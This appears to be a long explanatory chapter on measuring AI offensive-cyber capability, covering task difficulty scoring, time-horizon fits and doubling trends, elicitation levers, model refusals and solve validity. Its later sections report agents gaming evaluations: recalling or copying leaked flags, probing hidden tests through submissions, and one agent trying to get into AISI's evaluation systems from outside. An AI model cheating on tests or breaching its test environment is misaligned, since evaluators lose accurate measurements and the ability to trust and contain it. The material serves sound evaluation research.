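In Cybench, Zhang and colleagues rate each task's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the first team in the original contest took to solve it. These times range from two minutes to about 25 hours. Contest organisers already record them, so evaluators don't have to collect new timings. But the fastest team in a large contest is far from typical, and its members may work in parallel.

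The choice of whose time to measure can strongly affect the result. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) found that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people six minutes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) put the figure at about an hour, using a contest in which 3,994 human teams solved at least one challenge. The second study measured the median participant's effort, whereas Peters used Cybench's first solve times as his main guide for estimating other contest tasks. Peters later agreed that this difference could be a significant reason his figures were so low. It probably doesn't explain the whole tenfold gap, because he also gave each model only one attempt.

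Timing hired experts is more direct, and AISI did this for over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite. This method is slow and expensive, and another group of experts might be faster or slower. Someone who doesn't finish also has no completion time, and ignoring these failures makes the hardest tasks look easier than they are. Sperisen and colleagues found that even technical users with AI help had great difficulty solving the harder CTFs within eight hours. If five experts try a task with an eight-hour limit and only two finish, in five and seven hours, the finishers average six hours, but the median expert needs more than eight.

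For the rest of its suite, AISI uses experts' estimates. These take little effort to produce and can cover tasks that nobody has time to attempt, but they can be badly wrong, as the change from 14 to 20 hours for The Last Ones suggests. Someone who already knows the solution can easily underestimate the hours a newcomer would spend on false leads.

### Counting steps and scoring skills

Counting steps avoids having to time people, but whoever builds the range decides what counts as a step. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the seven-step Cooling Tower only half as often as the 32-step Last Ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the step counts.

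Irregular instead scores the skills that a task requires. Its SOLVE system covers finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the system to whole operations by adding reconnaissance, operational security (staying hidden), social engineering (manipulating people), and planning. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve challenges that score below 4, and an experienced researcher should be able to solve those below 7. Challenges that score from 7 to 8.9 require an expert, and those with higher scores require the very best experts.

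The evaluation's authors assign the scores before any model attempts the task, using tables that describe each level. For example, the size of the search in reconnaissance scores 0 if the task supplies the target's exact address, and 10 if the target actively hides almost everything about itself. The authors score every skill except planning separately at each step, then combine the scores:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

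Here c₁ to cₙ are the scores for the n skills, and the final subtraction stops skills that score zero from adding anything. Because the scale is exponential, the hardest skill largely determines the result. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security gets a combined score of 3.2. The same formula combines the steps into a total, to which Irregular adds one-fifth of the planning score.

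Irregular tried this on a ten-step exercise based on APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4, but the whole exercise scored 5.4. Every step was therefore within a newcomer's range, while the total was in the range for an experienced researcher. Planning added only about 0.8 points, and most of the remaining increase came from combining the steps. Ten steps of 3.0 would come to 5.3 even without planning. The total is a reasonable measure of the work involved, but a single problem scored at 5.4 would require more skill than any step in this exercise. Irregular publishes the score for each step alongside the total, so readers can see the difference.

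Irregular acknowledges that the SOLVE+ scale is subjective and has colleagues review the scores. The scale also rates difficulty for people, which may not match difficulty for models. The company's predicted difficulty levels for FrontierCyber had this problem, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. SOLVE+ is useful for operations that would take too long to time, but an outsider can check a claim that a task takes nine hours more easily than a score of 5.4.

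### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's best-known version uses a 50% success rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the horizon is different from how long an agent can work unattended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy measures the agent's working time, so it is not a time horizon.

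To estimate a horizon, testers run the model on many tasks with known human times and fit a curve to the successes and failures. The usual choice is a logistic curve. It uses the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance gives odds of 4. In this model, the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

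Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope. Each time t doubles, the log-odds of success fall by b.

For example, a hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 doublings shorter than 4 hours, which gives an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. With a slope of 0.5, the task must be 2.77 doublings shorter, and the 80% horizon is about 35 minutes.

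| Human time for the task | Success with slope 1 | Success with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 27% |

The two models tie at 50%, but the first is more reliable on short tasks and the second completes more than twice as many 16-hour tasks. Someone who wants an agent to make routine repairs unsupervised should prefer the first, while an attacker who can tolerate many failures might prefer the second.

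### AISI's doubling times

AISI mainly reports horizons at an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in its narrow suite.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The two rates should match if newer models have longer horizons but similar slopes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every eight months and 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months.

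AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but its earlier estimates relied on fewer models, so some of the difference may be due to better data. The February figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon. Doubling that every 4.7 months gives roughly 40 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview, released that month, solved every task in the suite estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

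### Why the suite can't place the newest models

The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time within the token limit, and the sixth every time without the limit.

A logistic curve can't show where a model's success starts to fall unless the model fails some tasks. If a model solves every task in a test, and the longest takes a person 12 hours, a horizon of 200 hours fits the results at least as well as one of 20. The results rule out very short horizons, but the lower limit is less certain than perfect scores suggest. If repeated attempts at the same task always ended the same way, a model that could solve 80% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-four chance of a perfect score on six tasks.

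*Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, excludes benchmarks on which a model scores 100%, because a logistic fit would be inappropriate. AISI's token limit keeps some failures in the data. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. The limit makes models easier to compare, but the resulting horizon measures what a model can do with a small number of tokens.

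Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them soon becomes impractical. Having five experts attempt a 40-hour task would take 200 hours of skilled work, and some might fail. AISI's ranges are longer than its narrow tasks, but it had only two when it made these estimates and did not use them to calculate horizons.

As an alternative, METR discusses comparing what people and agents cost to reach the same result, which still works when agents beat people at every budget. If an expert charges $1,200 for a job and an agent succeeds half the time at $20 per attempt, the agent costs $40 per success on average, or one-thirtieth of the expert's price. This ratio can keep changing after the agent's success rate has reached 100%. But the comparison still requires a human cost for every task, and it can't show whether the agent could do something harder.

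### Where people and models differ

Suppose the parcel company's website lets a customer order minus one delivery and pays out a refund. A curious person might find this flaw in five minutes. For a task of that length, the curve predicts that the invented model with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 1 would succeed more than 99% of the time. Yet the agents that Bouchari and colleagues tested struggled with flaws in a site's business rules, and an agent that never tried a negative number would fail every time.

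Short human times can also understate how difficult a task is. Some tasks in Peters's data take an expert half a second. Someone who types a familiar command that quickly has practised it for years, so the time doesn't reflect how hard the command would be to work out from scratch.

Some tasks that take an expert a long time are easy for a model. An expert might need ten hours to read through a large obfuscated program that a model can process in minutes. A model may also have training data describing a published flaw that a person would have to rediscover. In either case, success on a ten-hour task doesn't show that the model can carry out ten hours' worth of planning and experimentation. AISI had only six long tasks, so its estimates could be far too high or too low if those tasks happen to suit models unusually well or badly.

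Both kinds of mismatch make the fitted curve flatter, because the model fails some short tasks and solves some long ones. A shallow slope is therefore a sign that human time is a poor guide to how difficult tasks are for the model. Testers can look for the cause by fitting separate curves for different skills, if they have enough tasks for each.

### What the trend can still show

Horizons measure change more reliably than absolute ability because some errors cancel out. If AISI's experts were all twice as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Think Fast* likewise found that individual horizons were noisy but that exponential growth persisted under a range of assumptions. Its doubling times varied by subject from 246 to 387 days, so a trend in one field can't simply be applied to another.

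Errors that grow with task length don't cancel out. If experts estimate short tasks correctly but say a six-hour task takes 12 hours, the newest models' horizons will be too long and progress will look faster than it is. AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks, so its trend is least certain for those tasks.

Other groups have nevertheless found rapid growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which the AI safety firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The table compares the study's results with the other estimates.

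| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Five cyber benchmarks | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Narrow cyber suite | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Narrow cyber suite | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Seven cyber benchmarks and a new task set | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
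| METR data, analysed by AISI | Software engineering | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

These estimates are not fully independent. They all use METR's general method, and *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists Cybench, CyberGym and other familiar benchmarks among Lyptus's sources. Each estimate also holds only for a particular set-up. In Lyptus's study, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, which equals ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

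In a follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters acknowledges that his human times relied heavily on AI assistance instead of timings of professionals, and that all his data on longer tasks came from CTF contests. A rough doubling time is still useful because a government can use it to estimate how quickly its last assessment is going out of date, even if nobody knows exactly what a model with a three-hour horizon could do to a real company.

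All the estimates in the table predate GPT-6 Astra. After Astra and its successor solved Zero Energy, AISI called the rate of progress since April 2026 "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result supports the view that progress has been fast, but researchers can't estimate a new doubling time from one network. They would need many tasks of different lengths, including some that the newest models still fail.

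## Elicitation: giving the agent a fair chance to succeed

Elicitation means setting up an agent so that limits such as a small token budget don't hide what the model can do. In Lyptus Research's tests, raising the token budget more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon.

### Where elicitation begins and ends

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. For example, a model may know how to crack a password but fail because it has no way to run a command. Giving it a command shell lets it use what it already knows.

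Training a new ability is different from elicitation. If a model knew nothing about an encryption scheme and the tester trained it on thousands of worked examples, its success would show what the training had taught it. The boundary is blurred because fine-tuning (a further, usually short, round of training) can either teach a skill or bring out one the model already has. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) aims to measure what someone could plausibly achieve with a moderate amount of such work. By that standard, a little training that stops a model from garbling its commands counts as elicitation.

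Testers can also tune an agent to the test, usually by accident. A tester who reads the failed attempts and keeps adjusting the prompt will eventually write one that suits those tasks. METR therefore recommends making the adjustments on a development set and leaving a separate test set alone until the end. If the agent then does much better on the development set than on the test set, the tester has probably fitted the set-up to the development tasks.

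Even on the test set, METR lets testers correct what it calls spurious failures, such as software bugs or badly formatted commands, which one simple fix would resolve on almost any task. Testers may not correct a mistake in reasoning about a difficult technical point. Some failures are harder to classify. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer errors but may run out of tokens, so making it less cautious could help on one task and hurt on another. METR described these categories as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

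### The levers

| Lever | What the tester does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Adds a shell, debugger or browser | A tool made for one task gives away part of the solution |
| Prompt | Explains the tools and encourages planning | Advice turns into hints |
| Scaffold | Changes how the agent plans and delegates | The software does the hard part |
| Token budget | Lets each attempt run longer | The agent goes in circles at growing expense |
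| Compaction | Replaces old text with a summary | The summary omits something the agent needs |
| Repeated submissions | Accepts more than one answer | The agent guesses |
| Feedback | Tells the agent whether an answer is correct | The agent no longer has to judge its own work |
| Parallel attempts | Starts several fresh runs | A real target may allow only one try |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further | The model learns the test, or a new skill |
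| Removing safeguards | Turns off filters and refusals | Any escape from the test becomes more dangerous |

A token budget usually allows less work than its size suggests. If the budget counts input as well as output, the agent uses tokens to reread its history each time it acts. With 100,000 tokens of history, 500 actions use 50 million tokens, even if the agent writes only a few lines each time.

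Long attempts also fill the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Compaction gets around this limit by replacing earlier parts of the record with the model's own summary of them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest window among the models they tested. This let the agent keep working for millions of tokens.

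The summary can also ruin an attempt. Suppose an agent attacking the parcel company reads the database password early on, but the summary records only that it "examined the settings file". The agent then has to find the password again, and may not know that it ever had it. A very long summary, however, fills the context window it was supposed to clear. METR counts both as trade-offs, since the right length depends on the task.

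### When a refusal looks like inability

A model that declines a task scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each model three times on a 39-task version of Cybench, for 117 runs per model, and counted refusals as failures. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Success rate | Refused runs | Other failures |
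|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | 0 |

Luna and Terra are smaller models than Sol but scored far higher. Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved the other 11, so its 9.4% score doesn't measure its skill. This doesn't prove that Sol could have solved the runs it refused, because it may have refused harder tasks more often. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused every run before using any tools, so its score contains no information about its hacking ability.

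Both models were willing to investigate attacks. Kassianik and colleagues also tested them on Boss of the SOC, a set of 31 scored questions about simulated break-ins that the agent answers by searching security logs. Sol earned 91.4% of the points without refusing once, and Fable 5 earned 88.4%.

The researchers detected refusals partly by looking for apologies and similar phrases in replies that contained no command. METR lists less obvious refusals, in which agents describe how to do a task instead of doing it, finish an easier version, or give up with most of the budget left. Claude Opus 4.7's early stops on ExploitGym were similar. Someone has to read such a run to judge whether the model was unable to do the task, unwilling to do it, or right to stop.

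How to score a refusal depends on what the test is for. METR treats ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. That is reasonable if an attacker could obtain the model's weights. An attacker who can reach the model only through the developer's service can't retrain it as freely, so the refusal is a real obstacle, and a safeguard test should measure how strong it is. In a capability test, a refused run is closer to missing data than to a failure. This is one reason to run capability tests with the safeguards off, under tighter containment.

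### What a larger budget buys

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that the best models no longer got stuck early in an attempt. Until late 2025, testers could justify small budgets because agents did get stuck early. AISI and Irregular had each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, and both used forms of compaction.

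Larger token budgets helped both old and new models, but the newer ones gained more. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded that none of the tested models could solve those tasks.

AISI found roughly the same log-linear pattern as on The Last Ones, with each doubling of the budget adding about the same number of percentage points:

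s(B) = s(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

Here s is the success rate, B is the token budget, B₀ is a smaller budget for comparison, and g is the gain in s per doubling of the budget. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The line has to flatten eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

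Single attempts were still affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Repeated attempts make testing expensive. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $7,000 for one model.

AISI warns that it can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold, though comparing models with the same type of scaffold suggests that the models matter. AISI also had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data, and it had tested only cyber tasks.

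McFadyen and colleagues, based mainly at AISI, took up that last point. In their main experiment, they tested six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge, with five attempts per task under each of two feedback rules. They added existing AISI data on ten models attempting 71 CTF tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and on five models attempting The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million.

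On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at the token limit, but a model counted as improving if its success rate was rising by only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. With 355 runs per model, two solves between 25 million and 50 million tokens would be enough. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off after completing few steps, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing many.

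A task-by-task analysis of the CTFs shows more clearly what changed between models. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it. Their fitted trend implies that the chance of a task of average difficulty being within reach rose by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model (April 2025) to the newest (April 2026). On tasks within reach, the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest and succeeded about 22 points more often. But the hard tasks that only the new model can solve also take the most tokens, so a small fixed budget may understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, even though the new model uses tokens more efficiently.

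A token limit affects long tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. Tokens rose as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed five to ten times as many. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is somewhat doubtful because it is longer than any task in AISI's suite in the spring. The higher limit also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

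Some tasks benefit little from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and the score rose by 0.3 points. Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the log investigations, and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. AISI suggests that budget helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run an exploit to see whether it works, but it may get no sign that it has misread a log.

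### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester can spend 10 million tokens on one attempt or on ten attempts of a million each. If each short attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the ten will succeed 65% of the time. But if the task takes 2 million tokens, all ten will fail.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several short ones on their five non-cyber benchmarks. The closest to hacking is TerminalBench, in which agents carry out technical tasks at a command line. With 10 million tokens in total, one long attempt solved 66% of the tasks on average, and ten short ones solved 72%. The short attempts did better only once the total reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens. Newer models gained less from splitting the tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with a split budget. Cyber tasks may behave similarly, but the researchers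 didn't test that.

Other work outside security supports using a mixture of longer sessions and fresh ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents gain less and less from a longer session, until starting a fresh one uses tokens better. Agents can also work together. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams with a lead agent and workers beat single agents, at a substantially higher cost. A test with a single agent may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do, even if that agent has all the tokens it can use.

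### Telling the agent that it is wrong

McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per attempt in their main experiment. After each submission, the agent learned either whether the answer was correct or only that it had been saved, depending on the rule being tested. Under both rules, the prompt then invited the agent to refine its answer or try something different, and the software ended the attempt if the agent kept repeating itself.

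Extra submissions raised scores both with and without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, they added 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 with it. On TerminalBench, they added 8.4 points without feedback and 12.4 with it, but the effect of feedback was not statistically significant. The scoring was lenient even without feedback, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one the agent later abandoned.

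Telling an agent whether each answer is correct changes the skill being tested, because the agent no longer has to recognise its own mistakes or decide when it has finished. It only has to keep producing new ideas until one works. Suppose the parcel company is broken into and a tester asks an agent which of 40 staff accounts the intruder used. With feedback, an agent that hasn't opened a single log is certain to succeed if it names all 40 in turn. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for the same reason.

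For many attacks, though, feedback is realistic, because an attacker who tries a stolen password can see whether it works. The case for feedback is much weaker in an investigation, where nobody can tell the agent that it has blamed the wrong account. In the cyber data that McFadyen and colleagues reused, the agents always learned whether they had completed the task, so the study can't show how much this feedback contributed to their scores. Kassianik and colleagues chose a compromise on Cybench, allowing three submissions, which leaves room for a typing error but not for much guessing.

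### Cost per success

A larger budget usually produces more successes, so testers need a way to decide when to stop spending. Irregular proposes using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In this invented example, a tester makes 20 attempts at a task under each of three spending caps, and every attempt reaches its cap.

| Cap per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
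|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $40 | 1 | $40 |
| $8 | $160 | 6 | $27 |
| $30 | $600 | 7 | $86 |

The $2 cap stops attempts that were about to work, and the $30 cap keeps spending on attempts that went wrong long before, so both waste money. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the cap between them that wastes the least, here $8, to get the most information without overspending.

That is good advice for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal who watches expenses. It is less good for finding the limit of a model's ability. The seventh success cost an extra $440, which a government attacking a valuable target would hardly notice. If the task were one that no model had solved under a lower cap, a single expensive success would be the most important result of the test. (With only 20 attempts, of course, the difference between six and seven successes could easily be luck.)

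Testers can run attempts at one high spending cap and work out the results for lower caps from the records, which show where each attempt stood at each smaller amount. Kassianik and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash up to $2.10 per attempt on Cybench, and it solved 86.4% of the tasks at $1.45 per solved task. Cutting the same records off at 80 cents gave 76.1% at $1.03 per solved task. By the same accounting, the additional solves cost about $4.60 each, much more than either average.

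This shortcut works because the agents didn't know their budgets. An agent that knew it had only 80 cents might have hurried. But METR suggests telling agents how many tokens remain, so that they don't submit unchecked answers with most of the budget unused. A tester who does this should run each cap separately.

Refusals also distort the cost per solved task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest in the Cybench comparison, 42 cents, because its 106 refusals cost almost nothing. This figure is misleading unless the success rate is reported with it.

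### Attackers who improve their own agents

Attackers can improve an agent with the same methods testers use, and they may keep doing so after the test is over. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton (2025) asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The eight hours cost less than $36, and the attacker could not use outside expertise or a stronger model.

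The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and solved 58% of 36 school-level CTF tasks in a single attempt. Wei and colleagues tried making more attempts, allowing longer ones, rewriting the prompt after each failure, having the model redesign its own workflow, and training the model on its own successes. The best result was a relative gain of more than 40%, to a success rate above 81%. Rewriting the prompt worked best. The model read the record of its failed attempt and wrote itself new instructions, which added one step per try.

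The researchers ran the agent on 54 other tasks and fine-tuned the model on just the 33 successful trajectories. This was enough to improve its performance on tasks it hadn't seen. Longer training raised its single-attempt score on the practice tasks further but made its solutions more alike, so extra attempts were less likely to find something new.

The 40% figure mixes two kinds of improvement. The starting score allows one attempt per task, while the best result counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This comparison is fair when the attacker can start afresh, for example with a copy of a program on their own computer, but not when a login page locks the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues assess the two situations separately. Against a target that can't be reset, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing power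 and produced smaller gains within the small budget.

The size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to current models, which solve such puzzles easily. The argument behind the experiment holds up better: once a model's weights are public, its developer's test measures only the capability that others start from. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep raising the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and that they show it has stopped.

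### Too little help and too much

Elicitation can greatly affect the result of an assessment. AISI cites research that found some techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Low scores can also go out of date quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on its private hard tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data, scaffolding and tools. Because the scaffolding and tools changed along with the models, some of the ability may have been there earlier, but nobody knows how much.

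Too much help can make an agent seem more capable than it is. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in two simulated intrusions, either working autonomously, following a plan they had made themselves, or following a plan written by experts. The agents completed more tasks with the experts' plans, though they still failed often. Because that improvement partly reflects the experts' skill, it is useful for judging what a skilled attacker could do with an agent, but misleading as evidence that the agent could manage alone.

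AISI tries to control both errors with a checklist, dated July 2025 on its *Science of Evaluations* page. Researchers first establish a baseline, so they can tell what each change adds, and run a small pilot study. They don't use test tasks to train or adjust the agent. They look for glaring failures and fix them. They also report both the techniques that worked and those that didn't, so colleagues don't repeat the ones that failed.

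The protocol also matches the amount of help to the attacker. For the unskilled criminal in the parcel company example, a tester might allow a free, ready-made scaffold and a short prompt. For an experienced group, the tester could add a custom scaffold, fine-tuning and an expert's plan. Comparing the two scores would show how much the danger depends on the attacker's own skill.

When a test informs a decision about releasing a model, giving the agent too much help is usually safer than giving it too little. Reviewers can find excessive help by reading the prompt, the scaffold and the trajectories, and discount the result. They can't detect insufficient help this way, because the record of a failed attempt doesn't contain the method that would have worked. This favours generous budgets and good general tools, but not hints about a particular task, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

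METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally to let another team try. It also suggests testing the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which its makers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers can't recover the hidden ability, their elicitation is too weak, though recovering it shows only that the procedure works on abilities hidden in that way.

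## When a solve should count

A solve is valid if the agent reached the goal by using the ability the testers wanted to measure. A matching flag doesn't establish this, because an agent can remember the flag, find it online or get it through a fault in the test. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) splits the requirement into two parts. Task validity means that an agent completes the task if and only if it shows the required ability. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A benchmark that fails either requirement can pass agents that lack the ability or fail agents that have it.

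### How a score goes wrong

Public solutions are a familiar problem because they can let an agent get the flag without solving the challenge. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent could not download the program it had to analyse. It called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag, apparently from memory. In another run, the agent could not reach the website it had to attack, so it found the contest organisers' published solution and took the flag from it.

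An agent can also break the rules, for example by attacking the software that runs the test. METR (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol doing something similar on programming tasks, using its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

Guessing rarely works on CTFs, because flags are usually long. CAISI found that every model in its Cybench logs had tried to guess at least one flag and that no guess had succeeded. A guess is more likely to succeed when the answer is short, such as an account name.

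Sometimes a task's grader accepts an attack that failed. One goal in the original CVE-Bench was to make a website send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had received a request, so agents passed by contacting the server themselves. Another check accepted a database attack if a certain command appeared in the logs, even if the database had never run it. Zhu and colleagues report that fixing the first fault, which affected three tasks, lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, and that fixing the second, which affected nine, lowered them by up to 32.5%.

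Other faults make agents fail. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports problems, including missing files, in 26 of the 210 tasks in NYU CTF Bench.

Broken tasks can also encourage cheating. In both runs that Milner and colleagues describe, the agent looked for another way to get the flag after failing to reach the target. In AISI's most persistent case of cheating, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from outside.

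### Cheating and unintended routes

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules, taken to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, use a broader definition, in which an agent cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement, even if it breaks no stated rule.

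An unintended route is legitimate if it stays in scope, breaks no rule and relies on a weakness that a real attacker could also find. The table applies these distinctions to the invented parcel company.

| What the agent does | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Exploits the upload page and uses the password in the settings file | Valid solve |
| Finds the database password in an old log on the web server | Unintended but legitimate route |
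| Finds the flag itself in a log that the test's builder left behind | Invalid solve, caused by a faulty task |
| Attacks the computer that runs both containers | Cheating |

Careless employees do leave passwords in logs, but no real company has a flag in one, so the tester can't count a solve in which the agent finds the flag in a log. This holds even though the agent has done nothing wrong by AISI's definition. An agent that finds the password deserves credit for reaching the database, but not for any skill it didn't need to use.

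Some cases are harder to classify. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to take a website offline by exploiting a particular flaw, but it overwhelmed the site with data instead. Hamin and Edelman count this as cheating. Under AISI's definition it is less clear, because the website was in scope and the prompt didn't require the agent to use that flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives a new rule for such tasks, under which an agent fails if it causes the outcome without exploiting the described flaw. With that rule in the prompt, the same attack is cheating under either definition.

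In reverse-engineering tasks, it can be hard to judge whether a solve is legitimate. Searching a program for readable text is a normal first step, and sometimes it reveals the flag. The solve is valid if the puzzle's author put the flag there for beginners to find, but if the author left it there by accident, the agent has got the flag without any reverse engineering. The agent does the same thing in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know the intended solution to tell them apart.

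### Leaked solutions and their remedies

Human players routinely search the web for techniques during a CTF, so a ban on searching makes the test less realistic. When Lee and colleagues added web search to an existing agent, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench, whose tasks date from 2017 to 2023, rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

The logs show that the agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 cases and used a published write-up in eight. In one case, it installed a software package published for the benchmark and read the flag from that. The two success rates correspond to 68 and 130 solves out of 540, a difference of 62. Copied flags could account for the entire improvement, although the agent might have solved some of those tasks anyway.

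Blocking the internet stops agents from looking up answers but also removes legitimate help. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to consult documentation. It now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit approved websites. Testers who adopt this policy would still have to block any package that contains the answers.

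Restricting network access doesn't stop a model from remembering a solution. When Lee and colleagues told agents not to use prior knowledge of the task, the combined success rate of two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This suggests that memory had helped, but the evidence is weak. The drop amounts to 14 solves out of 360, nobody can check whether the models obeyed the instruction, and telling them to rely only on their own reasoning may also have discouraged them from using general knowledge.

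#### Private tasks

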